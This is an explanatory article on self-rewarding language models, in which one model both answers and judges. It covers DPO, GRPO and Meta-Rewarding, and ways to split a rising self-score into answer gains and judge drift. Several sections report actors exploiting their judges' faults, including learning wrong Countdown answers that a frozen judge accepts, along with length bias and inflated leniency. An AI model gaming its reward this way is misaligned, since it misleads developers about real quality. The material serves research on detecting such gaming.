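# Self-rewarding language models: training loops in which one model both answers and judges

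## One model in two roles, and what can make its self-score rise

A self-rewarding language model supplies the reward for its own training. It answers a set of prompts, scores its own answers, and learns from those scores to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The model is called the actor (or policy) when it answers and the judge when it scores. One round of answering, judging and training is an iteration. The actor and judge share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training the actor also changes the judge that scores the next iteration. A rising score may therefore come from better answers or from more lenient scoring.

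### Learning from preferences with a judge that stays fixed

The idea grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, which used no human labels, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the language model to earn higher scores. Human raters preferred the answers of the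 resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one marked better. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Training therefore raises the better answer's reward relative to the worse one's. Developers then freeze the reward model. Because it is accurate only for answers like those people compared, they add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. They can also retrain the reward model as the answers change, as Ouyang and colleagues describe doing, but each retraining needs new human comparisons.

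Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss that training makes as small as possible, on average over all the pairs. For a single pair it is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log h(y_w) - \log h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

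Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The ratio of the first to the second, $h(y)$, measures how much likelier training has made an answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. At the start, the two models give every answer the same probability, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on a pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

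This formula doesn't include the judge's scores, so a pair the judge scored 4.6 against 4.5 counts as much as one it scored 5 against 1.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt. It calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's value therefore matters relative to other answers to the same prompt.

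Neither algorithm depends on who or what judged the answers. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often use an answer key or unit tests. Essays and advice have no such check, and from 2023 researchers increasingly used a language model as the judge. The developer simply prompts the judge with the question, one or more answers and some instructions, and the judge writes a verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) distinguished judges that compare two answers, judges that grade a single answer, and judges that also receive a reference solution. GPT-4, their strongest judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

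The same study found that GPT-4, judging pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3. In one case GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. This weakness matters for self-rewarding because most loops use a reference-free judge, which sees the question and a candidate answer but no correct answer.

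### Putting the judge inside the model it trains

In a self-rewarding loop, the model being trained also scores the answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. First, human preference data are limited in amount and quality, and the people who supply them limit what a reward model can learn. Second, a frozen reward model cannot improve as the language model does, but a judge that shares the language model's weights might get better at judging as the model gets better at answering. Their judge prompt tells the model to give each answer up to five points, one each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.

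Self-judging also has practical advantages. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft-SVeRL* that it removes the separate reward model from the training run and remains possible when no stronger judge is available. Developers of large models have adopted it. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model with the actor network itself, which is trained by reinforcement learning in both roles and needs only a small set of human annotations.

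How often the judge changes depends on the design. In the scheme of Yuan and colleagues, one version of the model scores a whole batch of answers before training produces the next version, so the judge changes only between iterations. In step-by-step reinforcement learning, it can change at every update. A developer can also keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) calls a judge that changes during training a "moving judge" and a frozen one a "fixed judge". The fixed judge resembles the frozen reward model of RLHF and has the same strength and limit.

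In judge rewriting, training the actor changes the judge as a side effect, even without any training in judging. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied image generators that score their own pictures. They treated each reward as a plain number, so no training signal flowed back through the scoring computation. The judge still changed, because updating the generator altered weights that the judge also used.

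### Splitting a rise in the self-score

The self-score is the average score that the current judge gives to the current actor's answers. The loop produces it as a by-product, and people tend to plot it as evidence of progress. Dash and colleagues point out that an actor with a fixed outside judge can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge already scores highly, but when one model fills both roles, the reward can also rise because the judge has become more lenient.

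A little bookkeeping separates the two. Let $A_0$ be the old actor's answers and $A_1$ the new actor's answers to the same prompts, and let $J_0$ and $J_1$ be the old and the new judge. $J_0(A_1)$ is then the average score that the old judge gives to the new answers, and

$$J_1(A_1) - J_0(A_0) = \big[J_0(A_1) - J_0(A_0)\big] + \big[J_1(A_1) - J_0(A_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in score from new answers under the same judge, and the second is the change from a new judge scoring the same answers. The equation always holds because $J_0(A_1)$ is added once and subtracted once. Computing both brackets requires only a saved copy of the old model and one extra round of scoring.

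In an invented example on a five-point scale, the self-score rises from 3.6 to 4.4 over one iteration. The developer then runs the old judge on the new answers and gets 4.1, so 0.5 of the 0.8 rise comes from the answers and 0.3 from the judge. Running the new judge on the old answers would complete the table of four combinations.

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3.6 | 4.1 |
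| New judge | 3.7 | 4.4 |

We can see from the fourth number that the split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the judge first, on the old answers, would attribute 0.1 of the rise to the judge and 0.7 to the answers. Both splits are valid, and they differ because the judge has become more generous mainly towards the kind of answer that the actor now writes. The order in the equation is more useful for a training loop because the scores of the new answers feed the next update.

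The second bracket measures judge drift, which is any change over training in how the judge scores the same answers. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term differently, for a fixed judge that loses agreement with human evaluators because the cases it judges have changed. Chen and Pan compute the same quantity as the second bracket for single images, subtracting a locked judge's score from the current judge's. The subtraction cancels any bias that the two judges share, so zero drift doesn't show that the current judge is good. Small drifts also add up. Ten iterations that each add 0.05 raise the self-score by half a point, even though each increase may be too small to distinguish from the noise in the judge's scores.

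The comparison should change only the judge. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, tests what is lost when the actor replaces a stronger judge, GPT-5.4. It re-sends the archived judging prompts, word for word, to the actor's preceding checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). If one model had instead been trained under each judge, the actors would have differed as well as the judges.

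A fixed probe serves a similar purpose over a whole run. It is a set of answers that the developer keeps unchanged and rescores at every iteration, so any movement in the scores must come from the judge. Chen and Pan built theirs before training started, from pairs of one good and one bad image for the same prompt. A frozen judge necessarily ranked the pairs equally well at every checkpoint, while the shared judge got worse at it. In the invented table, the scores of the old answers moved by only 0.1, while those of the new answers moved by 0.3. A developer who rescores only old answers can miss drift that is concentrated on new ones, so it helps to run the old judge on the new answers as well.

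That leaves the first bracket, the 0.5 that came from the answers. This rise may reflect improvement, or it may reflect exploitation, in which the actor moves towards bad answers that an unchanged judge scores highly because of its own faults. A mixture of the two is also possible, and probably common. Rescoring with any version of the judge can't separate improvement from exploitation, because both can receive the same scores. Separating them takes an external check, a measure of quality that the loop never trains on. For example, if human raters using the same scale give the old answers 3.5 and the new ones 3.9, most of the 0.5 looks like real improvement. If they instead give the new answers 3.2, the actor has learned to produce answers that the judge scores higher but people score lower.

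The strongest external check is an answer key. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the experimenters logged the true correctness of all 25,600 answers in each training run and tracked the gap between reward and correctness as the actor changed. Chen and Pan had no answer key for pictures, so they used a panel of three separately trained image scorers along with standard benchmarks. Such a panel shares no weights with the loop but can have blind spots of its own. *DRACO* makes clear that its figures measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not correctness. A check stops being external once the loop trains on it. When Chen and Pan later used the panel's scores in training as a repair, they had to rely on the benchmarks for the final evaluation.

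### Leniency and discrimination

A drift of 0.3 in the average score isn't enough to tell whether training has suffered. Leniency is a rise in the scores given to the same answers. Discrimination is how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones, whatever its average score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* includes a judge that was too strict, with rewards 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth, but still scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% of the time.

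Suppose that a judge scores three answers to one prompt 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6, and that drift adds 0.5 to every score. The scores become 4.3, 4.7 and 5, because the scale stops at 5. The order is unchanged, so DPO receives the same pair of best and worst answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences it implies nor the best policy under it. GRPO is also unaffected while the scores stay below the ceiling, because it subtracts the group's average, which removes any amount added to every score. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) conclude that, in practice, the differences between scores have to stay faithful but their absolute level does not matter.

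If leniency added 1.5 to each score instead, the scores would be 5.3, 5.7 and 6.1. But the scale stops at 5, so all three answers get a 5 and the judge no longer distinguishes between them. With no best or worst answer, there is no pair to train on, and under GRPO every advantage is zero.

A judge that uses only a few of the available scores can produce many ties, even if those scores are below the maximum. When Stranges and Yang had a language model score answers from 1 to 10, the scores clustered around 7 and 8, and 42.78% of the answer pairs tied. Yuan and colleagues found similar clustering at 4 out of 5 while preparing their judge's training examples, and discarded some of those examples.

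Uneven drift is worse than a tie. If the judge starts to favor a confident tone and raises the 3.8 answer to 4.7 while leaving the other two scores unchanged, the pair reverses and the actor learns to imitate the worst of the three answers. The average rises by only 0.3, and it would not rise at all if other scores fell by the same total amount, so a flat self-score doesn't show that the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones.

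Pure leniency still does damage wherever a loop uses a pass mark. If training keeps every answer that scores at least 4, a judge that adds half a point lets in answers it would once have marked 3.5, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, will usually go up. Leniency also misleads anyone who reads the self-score as a measure of quality. Saying that a judge's standard has "loosened" can mean either that it gives higher marks for the same work or that it has become worse at telling which work is better. The average score on a fixed probe reveals the first fault. Detecting the second requires a probe with trustworthy labels of good and bad, and a count of how often the judge ranks a good answer above a bad one.

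Training can also make a judge more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained a judge on marks that a synchronized copy of the same model gave to the judge's reasoning. For their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on a human-verified test set rose by 12.9 points, although the reward never used that set's labels. Higher marks may also be a correction if the old judge was too harsh, as the strict judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was.

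## The self-rewarding loop, step by step

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University released the first full version of the loop in January 2024, and the idea that a judge could improve as a by-product of training goes back to that work. They built the loop on Llama 2 70B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, and measured how well the model judged as well as how well it answered. Far stronger models have since replaced Llama 2 70B, but later loops still borrow the steps of this one.

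### Two small sets of human data

The raw model, M0, only continues text, so before starting the loop, Yuan and colleagues used examples from Open Assistant to teach it to answer and to judge. Open Assistant is a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked answers. For answering, they used 3,200 English prompts, each with an answer that people had ranked best.

Examples of judging were harder to get, because the volunteers had ranked answers without scoring them or explaining their choices. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model on the 3,200 answering examples alone and prompted it to write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each human answer. They kept its evaluations only where the scores ranked the answers in the same order as the volunteers had. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing.

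Ordinary fine-tuning on both sets produced M1, the first model that could run the loop. The model trained only on the answering examples was the baseline for later comparisons.

In a side experiment, Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples and started the loop from the baseline. The model often failed to follow the scoring format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. Two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable preference pairs, compared with several thousand per round in the main run. The resulting models still beat the baseline, but they performed much worse than the models first trained on judging examples.

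### The five-point prompt

Following the judge prompt, the model builds up the score one point at a time. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, even if it is incomplete, and the second for covering a substantial part of the question. It earns the third for usefully answering the question's basic elements. For the fourth, it must read as if an AI assistant wrote it, and be direct, comprehensive and well organized. The fifth is for an expert, engaging answer that fits the question and contains nothing extraneous. The model then writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total score.

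This wording made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues had first tried a prompt from earlier work that also used a five-point scale but described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. With that prompt, the baseline model ranked only 26.6% of answer pairs the way people had, and its scores correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings. With the additive prompt, the same model got 65.1% of pairs right. They argue that a model struggles to break a multiple-choice question into parts, which the additive prompt has already done.

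The judge awards none of the five points directly for correctness. The fifth comes closest because its criterion mentions expert knowledge, but the judge has no reference solution to compare the answer with. A wrong answer that is fluent and well organized can therefore earn most of the points unless the judge notices the error.

### One prompt through a full round

New prompts come from outside the loop. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote them using the human-written prompts as examples, and a filter removed near-duplicates. Changes in the actor therefore couldn't affect the prompts it received. Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could write prompts. All 30 attempts were usable, although M2 and M3 tended to go on to answer the prompts they had written.

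Suppose one of these prompts is "How do I keep fresh basil for a week?" M1 writes four answers, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. It then grades each answer three times, because its grades vary between attempts, and uses the average as the answer's score. The answers and scores here are invented.

| Answer | Advice | Three verdicts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrap it in a damp paper towel | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
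| B | Stand the stems in water at room temperature, change the water, and freeze what is left over | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| C | Keep it in the coldest part of the fridge | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| D | Stand the stems in water at room temperature | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

B and C become the preference pair, and A and D play no further part. DPO then makes B likelier relative to C.

This is a useful pair, since cold blackens basil leaves. But B is also the longest of the four answers, and the pair doesn't show which difference raised its score. If longer answers win most of the pairs, the actor will learn to write longer answers, whether or not length made them better.

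In the actual run, M1's answers and verdicts yielded 3,964 pairs, and DPO on them turned M1 into M2. M2 then answered and graded another batch of prompts, which yielded 6,942 pairs for training M3. The conference version of the study by Yuan and colleagues gives the batch sizes as about 5,000 prompts for the first and about 15,000 for later ones, so the share of prompts that produced a pair fell from roughly 79% to 46%. One possible cause is more frequent ties, which would fit the finding in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) that the winning and losing answers in such loops become more alike, leaving DPO less to learn from.

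The losing answers turned out to be necessary. When Yuan and colleagues instead added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the data for ordinary fine-tuning, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

The loop also had some outside supervision. During DPO, the team saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared each checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one on 253 validation prompts. Claude 2 supplied no preference pairs, but the team used its comparisons to decide when to stop, so they could end a round before the actor moved too far toward answers that only its own judge rated highly.

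### What three iterations did to the actor

The main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate doubled between M1 and M3, and the answers more than doubled in length.

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor: win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Actor: average answer length, in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
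| Judge: answer pairs ordered as people ordered them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Judge: perfect scores that went to the answer people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

GPT-4 also compared the models directly on 256 other prompts, and the trend was the same. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The rest were ties.

It is hard to know how much of this reflects better answers. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings, and that length may have contributed to their results. GPT-4 shares no weights with Llama 2, so training the loop's own judge couldn't change GPT-4's judgments. But GPT-4 is also a language model, and if both judges overrate long answers, the actor can exploit that bias in the loop's judge and also score well with GPT-4.

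In a human evaluation, three of the researchers compared each version's answers to 50 of the test prompts with the baseline's, without knowing which model had written which, and took a majority vote. Later versions won by larger margins, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge. This makes it unlikely that the gains were only an artefact of how GPT-4 judges answers, but the sample is small, the raters had built the system, and human raters can also favour longer answers.

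The model improved less in mathematics, coding and reasoning than in other categories. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, its score in those three areas rose from 3.83 to 4.17 between M1 and M3, while its score in the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the seed prompts, which contained little reasoning, and suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

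The study also included nine standard benchmarks with known correct answers, and I count these as the most independent evidence in it.

M3 scored lower than M1 on seven of the nine benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The doubled win rate therefore can't be read as a general gain in ability. But the declines don't prove that M3 was a worse assistant. Several of the benchmarks score which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, which has little to do with writing a helpful reply, and Ouyang and colleagues had seen similar losses when they trained InstructGPT.

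The conference version adds a fourth iteration, which was tested only on AlpacaEval and scored 22.97%. The successive gains were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and Yuan and colleagues expected them to stop eventually. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) attribute such early levelling-off to training the model's answering while neglecting its judging. The original experiment used one base model and few rounds, so it can't show whether a longer run would stall or get worse.

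### What three iterations did to the judge

Yuan and colleagues tested each version as a judge by having it score held-out human-written answers, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. Pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the judge ordered the same way people did, rose from 65.1% for the baseline to 81.7% for M3. Training on 1,630 judging examples, filtered using human rankings, produced 13.6 points of that 16.6-point gain in M1, before any self-rewarding. Two rounds of self-rewarding added the other 3 points.

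The 3-point gain may well be real, since the correlation with human rankings also rose, from 0.279 for M1 to 0.349 for M3. But the study reports no error bars, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 541 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is similar to the gains at the two steps (1.7 and 1.3 points).

The results for the judge's perfect scores were less encouraging. Only 43.2% of the answers to which M3 gave 5 out of 5 were the ones people had ranked first, slightly fewer than for M2. With an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, a judge that gave 5s at random would reach about 35%, so M3 was only modestly better than chance. These scores matter most to the actor because the loop takes its winning answers from the top of the scale.

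After M1, the DPO training data contained only pairs of answers to ordinary prompts, with no new examples of judging. The model's judging still changed because it uses the same weights to answer and to judge. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judging improved because grading an answer against a list of criteria is itself a form of instruction following, which the model was getting better at.

That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and another of their findings gives some reason to doubt it. When they mapped the training examples by similarity, the judging examples lay well apart from the rest. They used this to explain why learning to judge had left the model's answering almost unchanged, with 30.5% wins and 30.9% losses against the baseline. If the two tasks are that separate, it is less obvious why practice at answering would improve judging. Nothing in the procedure pushes the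 judge towards accuracy or penalizes it for contradicting its earlier verdicts.

The held-out answers are fixed and have human labels, so they measure how well the judge tells better answers from worse ones. But people wrote them, while the judge inside the loop grades the model's own answers, which were changing and getting longer. A judge could keep ranking the human-written answers correctly while becoming too generous to 2,500-character answers like M3's. The judge could also have become more lenient overall without anyone noticing, because the study reports how well the scores ranked the answers but not how high the scores were. Having M1 grade M3's answers would have helped check for both problems.

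### Judging a solution one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) focus on mathematics, where the original loop helped least. They argue that a single score is too coarse for a long solution and that comparing two candidate steps is easier for a model. In a test with GPT-4o as the judge, its comparisons of steps agreed with human evaluation at a rate of 0.88, against 0.32 for its scores of whole solutions. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of comparing steps, because a guess between two options is more likely to be right than a guess at a score.

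Their loop builds each solution step by step. The actor proposes six candidates for the next step, and the judge compares them with one another. A candidate's score is the number of others it beats:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} O(s_i, s_j),$$

where $O(s_i, s_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers candidate $s_i$ to candidate $s_j$, and 0 otherwise. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair, the best one joins the solution, and the actor proposes six more. If all the candidates tie, the procedure goes back one step.

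The DPO loss keeps its form, but $x$ is now the problem plus the steps so far, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are single steps. Because the winner and loser share the same $x$, the pair shows where one line of reasoning became better than another. With pairs of whole solutions, the model has to learn where that happened during training.

The initial judge relied heavily on stronger or specialized models. OpenAI's o1 split 28,889 worked solutions into steps for the answering examples. For the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to mark steps as right or wrong, used it to find pairs of better and worse steps, and had o1 compare each pair in both orders. They kept about 4,200 training pairs on which o1 chose the same step both times and agreed with the step-marking model.

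Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters went through three rounds of self-rewarding, from M1 to M4, and were tested on six mathematics benchmarks with answer keys. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, and the larger one's from 55.9% to 60.6%. With the whole-answer loop on the same base models, the smaller model's average rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, while the larger one's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

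These averages count AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40, as much as benchmarks many times their size. About four-fifths of the larger model's gain came from those two tests, where it solved eight more problems in total. On the much larger MATH benchmark, it improved only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The smaller model's rise on MATH, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is firmer evidence for the step-by-step method, since the whole-answer loop raised the score only from 69.0% to 70.2%.

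The judge's accuracy hardly changed after its initial training. On 500 held-out pairs of steps, training on the seed data raised the smaller model's accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds it was 92.2%. The larger model went from 73.4% to 95.6% and ended at 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe a slight dip followed by a recovery as mathematical ability improved, but these changes amount to a few pairs out of 500. The labels came from o1 and the step-marking model, so the test measures how well the judge matched their judgments.

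Training changed the style of the solutions. On MATH, the larger model's average solution shrank from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew by more than half, so total length stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge's preferences. When the judge compares single steps, a step that gets more done has an advantage.

### Reinforcement learning on verdicts of right or wrong

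Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (later retitled *RLSR*), replaced preference pairs with reinforcement learning. Their judge receives the question and the final answer, but not the working, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". GRPO turns these verdicts into training signals. For example, if the judge accepts two of eight answers to a problem, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, even if it is wrong, and each rejected answer gets about −0.6.

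The judge and actor began as the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but Simonds and colleagues froze the judge to keep the rewards stable. A frozen judge cannot drift, so any failure must come from its original faults and the actor's ability to find them.

The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, the player can make 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. A simple program can check any answer, so the experimenters could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones throughout. They tried four judge prompts, some more explicit than others. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Under three of the prompts, the actor then learned to produce kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from the true reward.

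Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the false-positive rate stayed low. The actor improved by about 20% over its starting point, roughly as much as when the checking program supplied the reward. This shows that self-judging can match a formal check on a task where verifying is easier than solving. But Simonds and colleagues had refined the prompt to reduce false positives, and they used the checking program to identify which prompts failed. On a task without such a program, a developer would have to read the answers to identify them.

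The next experiments used integration problems with known solutions. The judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, but the actor still improved. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, and because the judge was frozen, this must reflect a change in the answers. Some of the apparent false positives were correct answers in a format that the checking software couldn't read.

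For the hardest test, the model trained on 9,000 generated variants of integration problems, with only its frozen copy providing rewards. It scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement over the base model. The exam has only 20 problems, so the improvement is modest, and the lead over GPT-4o, which scored 42%, is too small to be meaningful.

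When GPT-4o instead judged a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, that model's score rose from 50% to 67%, well above GPT-4o's own score. GPT-4o was also much less sensitive to the wording of the judge prompt. A judge can evidently teach an actor to solve problems that the judge would fail, at least where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

The self-judged model eventually stopped improving, and Simonds and colleagues suspect the frozen judge had become the limit. They propose letting the judge improve along with the actor, but this would again allow the drift that freezing the judge had ruled out.

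## Training the judge on verdicts the model itself prefers

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tried training the judge alongside the actor without collecting new human labels. Their method, Meta-Rewarding, gives the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two verdicts on the same answer and picks the better one. The preferred verdicts become training examples for the judge.

Wu and colleagues hoped that a better judge would keep the actor's improvement from levelling off early and stop the actor from exploiting the judge's faults. This depends on the model being able to tell good judgments from bad ones, and their measurements show that the judge became much more generous with its scores during training.

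### From eleven verdicts to one training pair

Wu and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the original loop, then ran four iterations, each with 5,000 prompts from the same source as before.

For each prompt, the actor writes seven answers. The judge then uses the original five-point scoring prompt to write eleven verdicts per answer, each with a short justification and a score. As in the original loop, the averaged scores determine the preference pairs that train the actor.

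To train the judge, the method selects the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores vary most. The judge is least certain about that answer, so its verdicts differ enough for a comparison to be informative. The meta-judge receives the question, the answer, the five-point criteria and two of the verdicts, but no correct answer or human score. It explains which verdict applies the criteria more accurately and names a winner.

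Language models often favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt, so the meta-judge compares each pair of verdicts twice, with the order swapped. Eleven verdicts form 55 pairs, which makes up to 110 comparisons for a single answer. The method also gives less credit for wins in whichever position wins more often. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the total wins of verdicts shown first and second, the weights are

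$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1+W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1+W_2}.$$

A "battle matrix" $B$ collects the results. Its entry $B_{mn}$ is the credit that verdict $m$ earned against verdict $n$: $\omega_1$ if $m$ won when shown first, plus $\omega_2$ if $m$ won when shown second. Ties and unreadable replies earn nothing. The method then gives each verdict an Elo score, a rating like those of chess players, by finding the ratings $\varepsilon$ that maximize

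$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\frac{e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}.$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that $m$ beats $n$. The verdicts with the highest and lowest ratings become a preference pair. The meta-judge tended to pick long verdicts, so Wu and colleagues discarded pairs in which the winning verdict exceeded a length limit.

DPO then trains the model on answer pairs and verdict pairs together. For a verdict pair, the prompt $x$ in the DPO loss is the judging prompt, with the question and answer filled in, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are complete verdicts, including their scores. The first two iterations used both kinds of pair, but the last two used only answer pairs. Wu and colleagues report that the meta-judge's position bias had hindered further improvement in the third iteration.

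### An example with three verdicts

Suppose that a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the actor replies, clearly and politely, that ten minutes is about right. Ten minutes gives a hard yolk. The judge writes three verdicts, invented here:

- V1 gives 2 points and objects that ten minutes is too long.
- V2 gives 4 points, praising the direct answer but asking for more detail.
- V3 gives 5 points and calls the answer expert and well organized.

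Suppose also that, over the whole batch, verdicts shown first win 60% of comparisons. Then $\omega_1$ is 0.4 and $\omega_2$ is 0.6. The meta-judge makes six comparisons.

| Shown first | Shown second | Winner | Credit to winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | V2 | V1 | 0.4 |
| V2 | V1 | V2 | 0.4 |
| V2 | V3 | V2 | 0.4 |
| V3 | V2 | V3 | 0.4 |
| V1 | V3 | V3 | 0.6 |
| V3 | V1 | V3 | 0.4 |

V1 and V2 each win when shown first, so they split the credit evenly, as do V2 and V3. Only the comparison between V3 and V1 has a clear winner, with V3 getting 1.0 and V1 getting 0. The fitted ratings are about 0.84 for V3, 0 for V2 and −0.84 for V1, which give V3 an 84% chance of beating V1.

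V3 and V1 therefore become the training pair. DPO makes V3's praise and score of 5 more likely relative to V1's correction and score of 2, so the judge learns to overlook the mistake. If the meta-judge had identified ten minutes as too long, V1 would have won and DPO would have made the judge stricter. The swapped orders and the weights correct for position bias, but not for a meta-judge that consistently prefers the wrong verdict.

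### Keeping the answers short

In the original loop, the answers more than doubled in length. Wu and colleagues countered this by treating answers with nearby scores as equally good, using a setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 to define "nearby". If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the winner is the shortest answer that scores at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$. The loser is the longest answer that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$.

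For example, if the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.32, any answer scoring 4.48 or more can be chosen. A 1,700-character answer with a score of 4.5 is then chosen over a 2,600-character answer with a score of 4.8. Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the original rule.

The first iteration used a $\rho$ of 0 and discarded pairs whose winning answer exceeded 2,500 characters. Wu and colleagues then raised $\rho$ to 0.32 for two iterations and to 0.4 for the last. The average AlpacaEval answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters over the whole run. It would have reached 2,212 if the final iteration had used a $\rho$ of 0.

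### What the actor gained

The main test was again AlpacaEval 2.0, but with a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in answer length. Wu and colleagues also used Arena-Hard, a set of harder user questions. Their baseline was the self-rewarding loop with the same kind of length control but no meta-judge.

| | Starting model | After judging examples | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
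|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Meta-Rewarding | 22.9% | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, self-rewarding | 22.9% | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 20.6% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 20.6% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |

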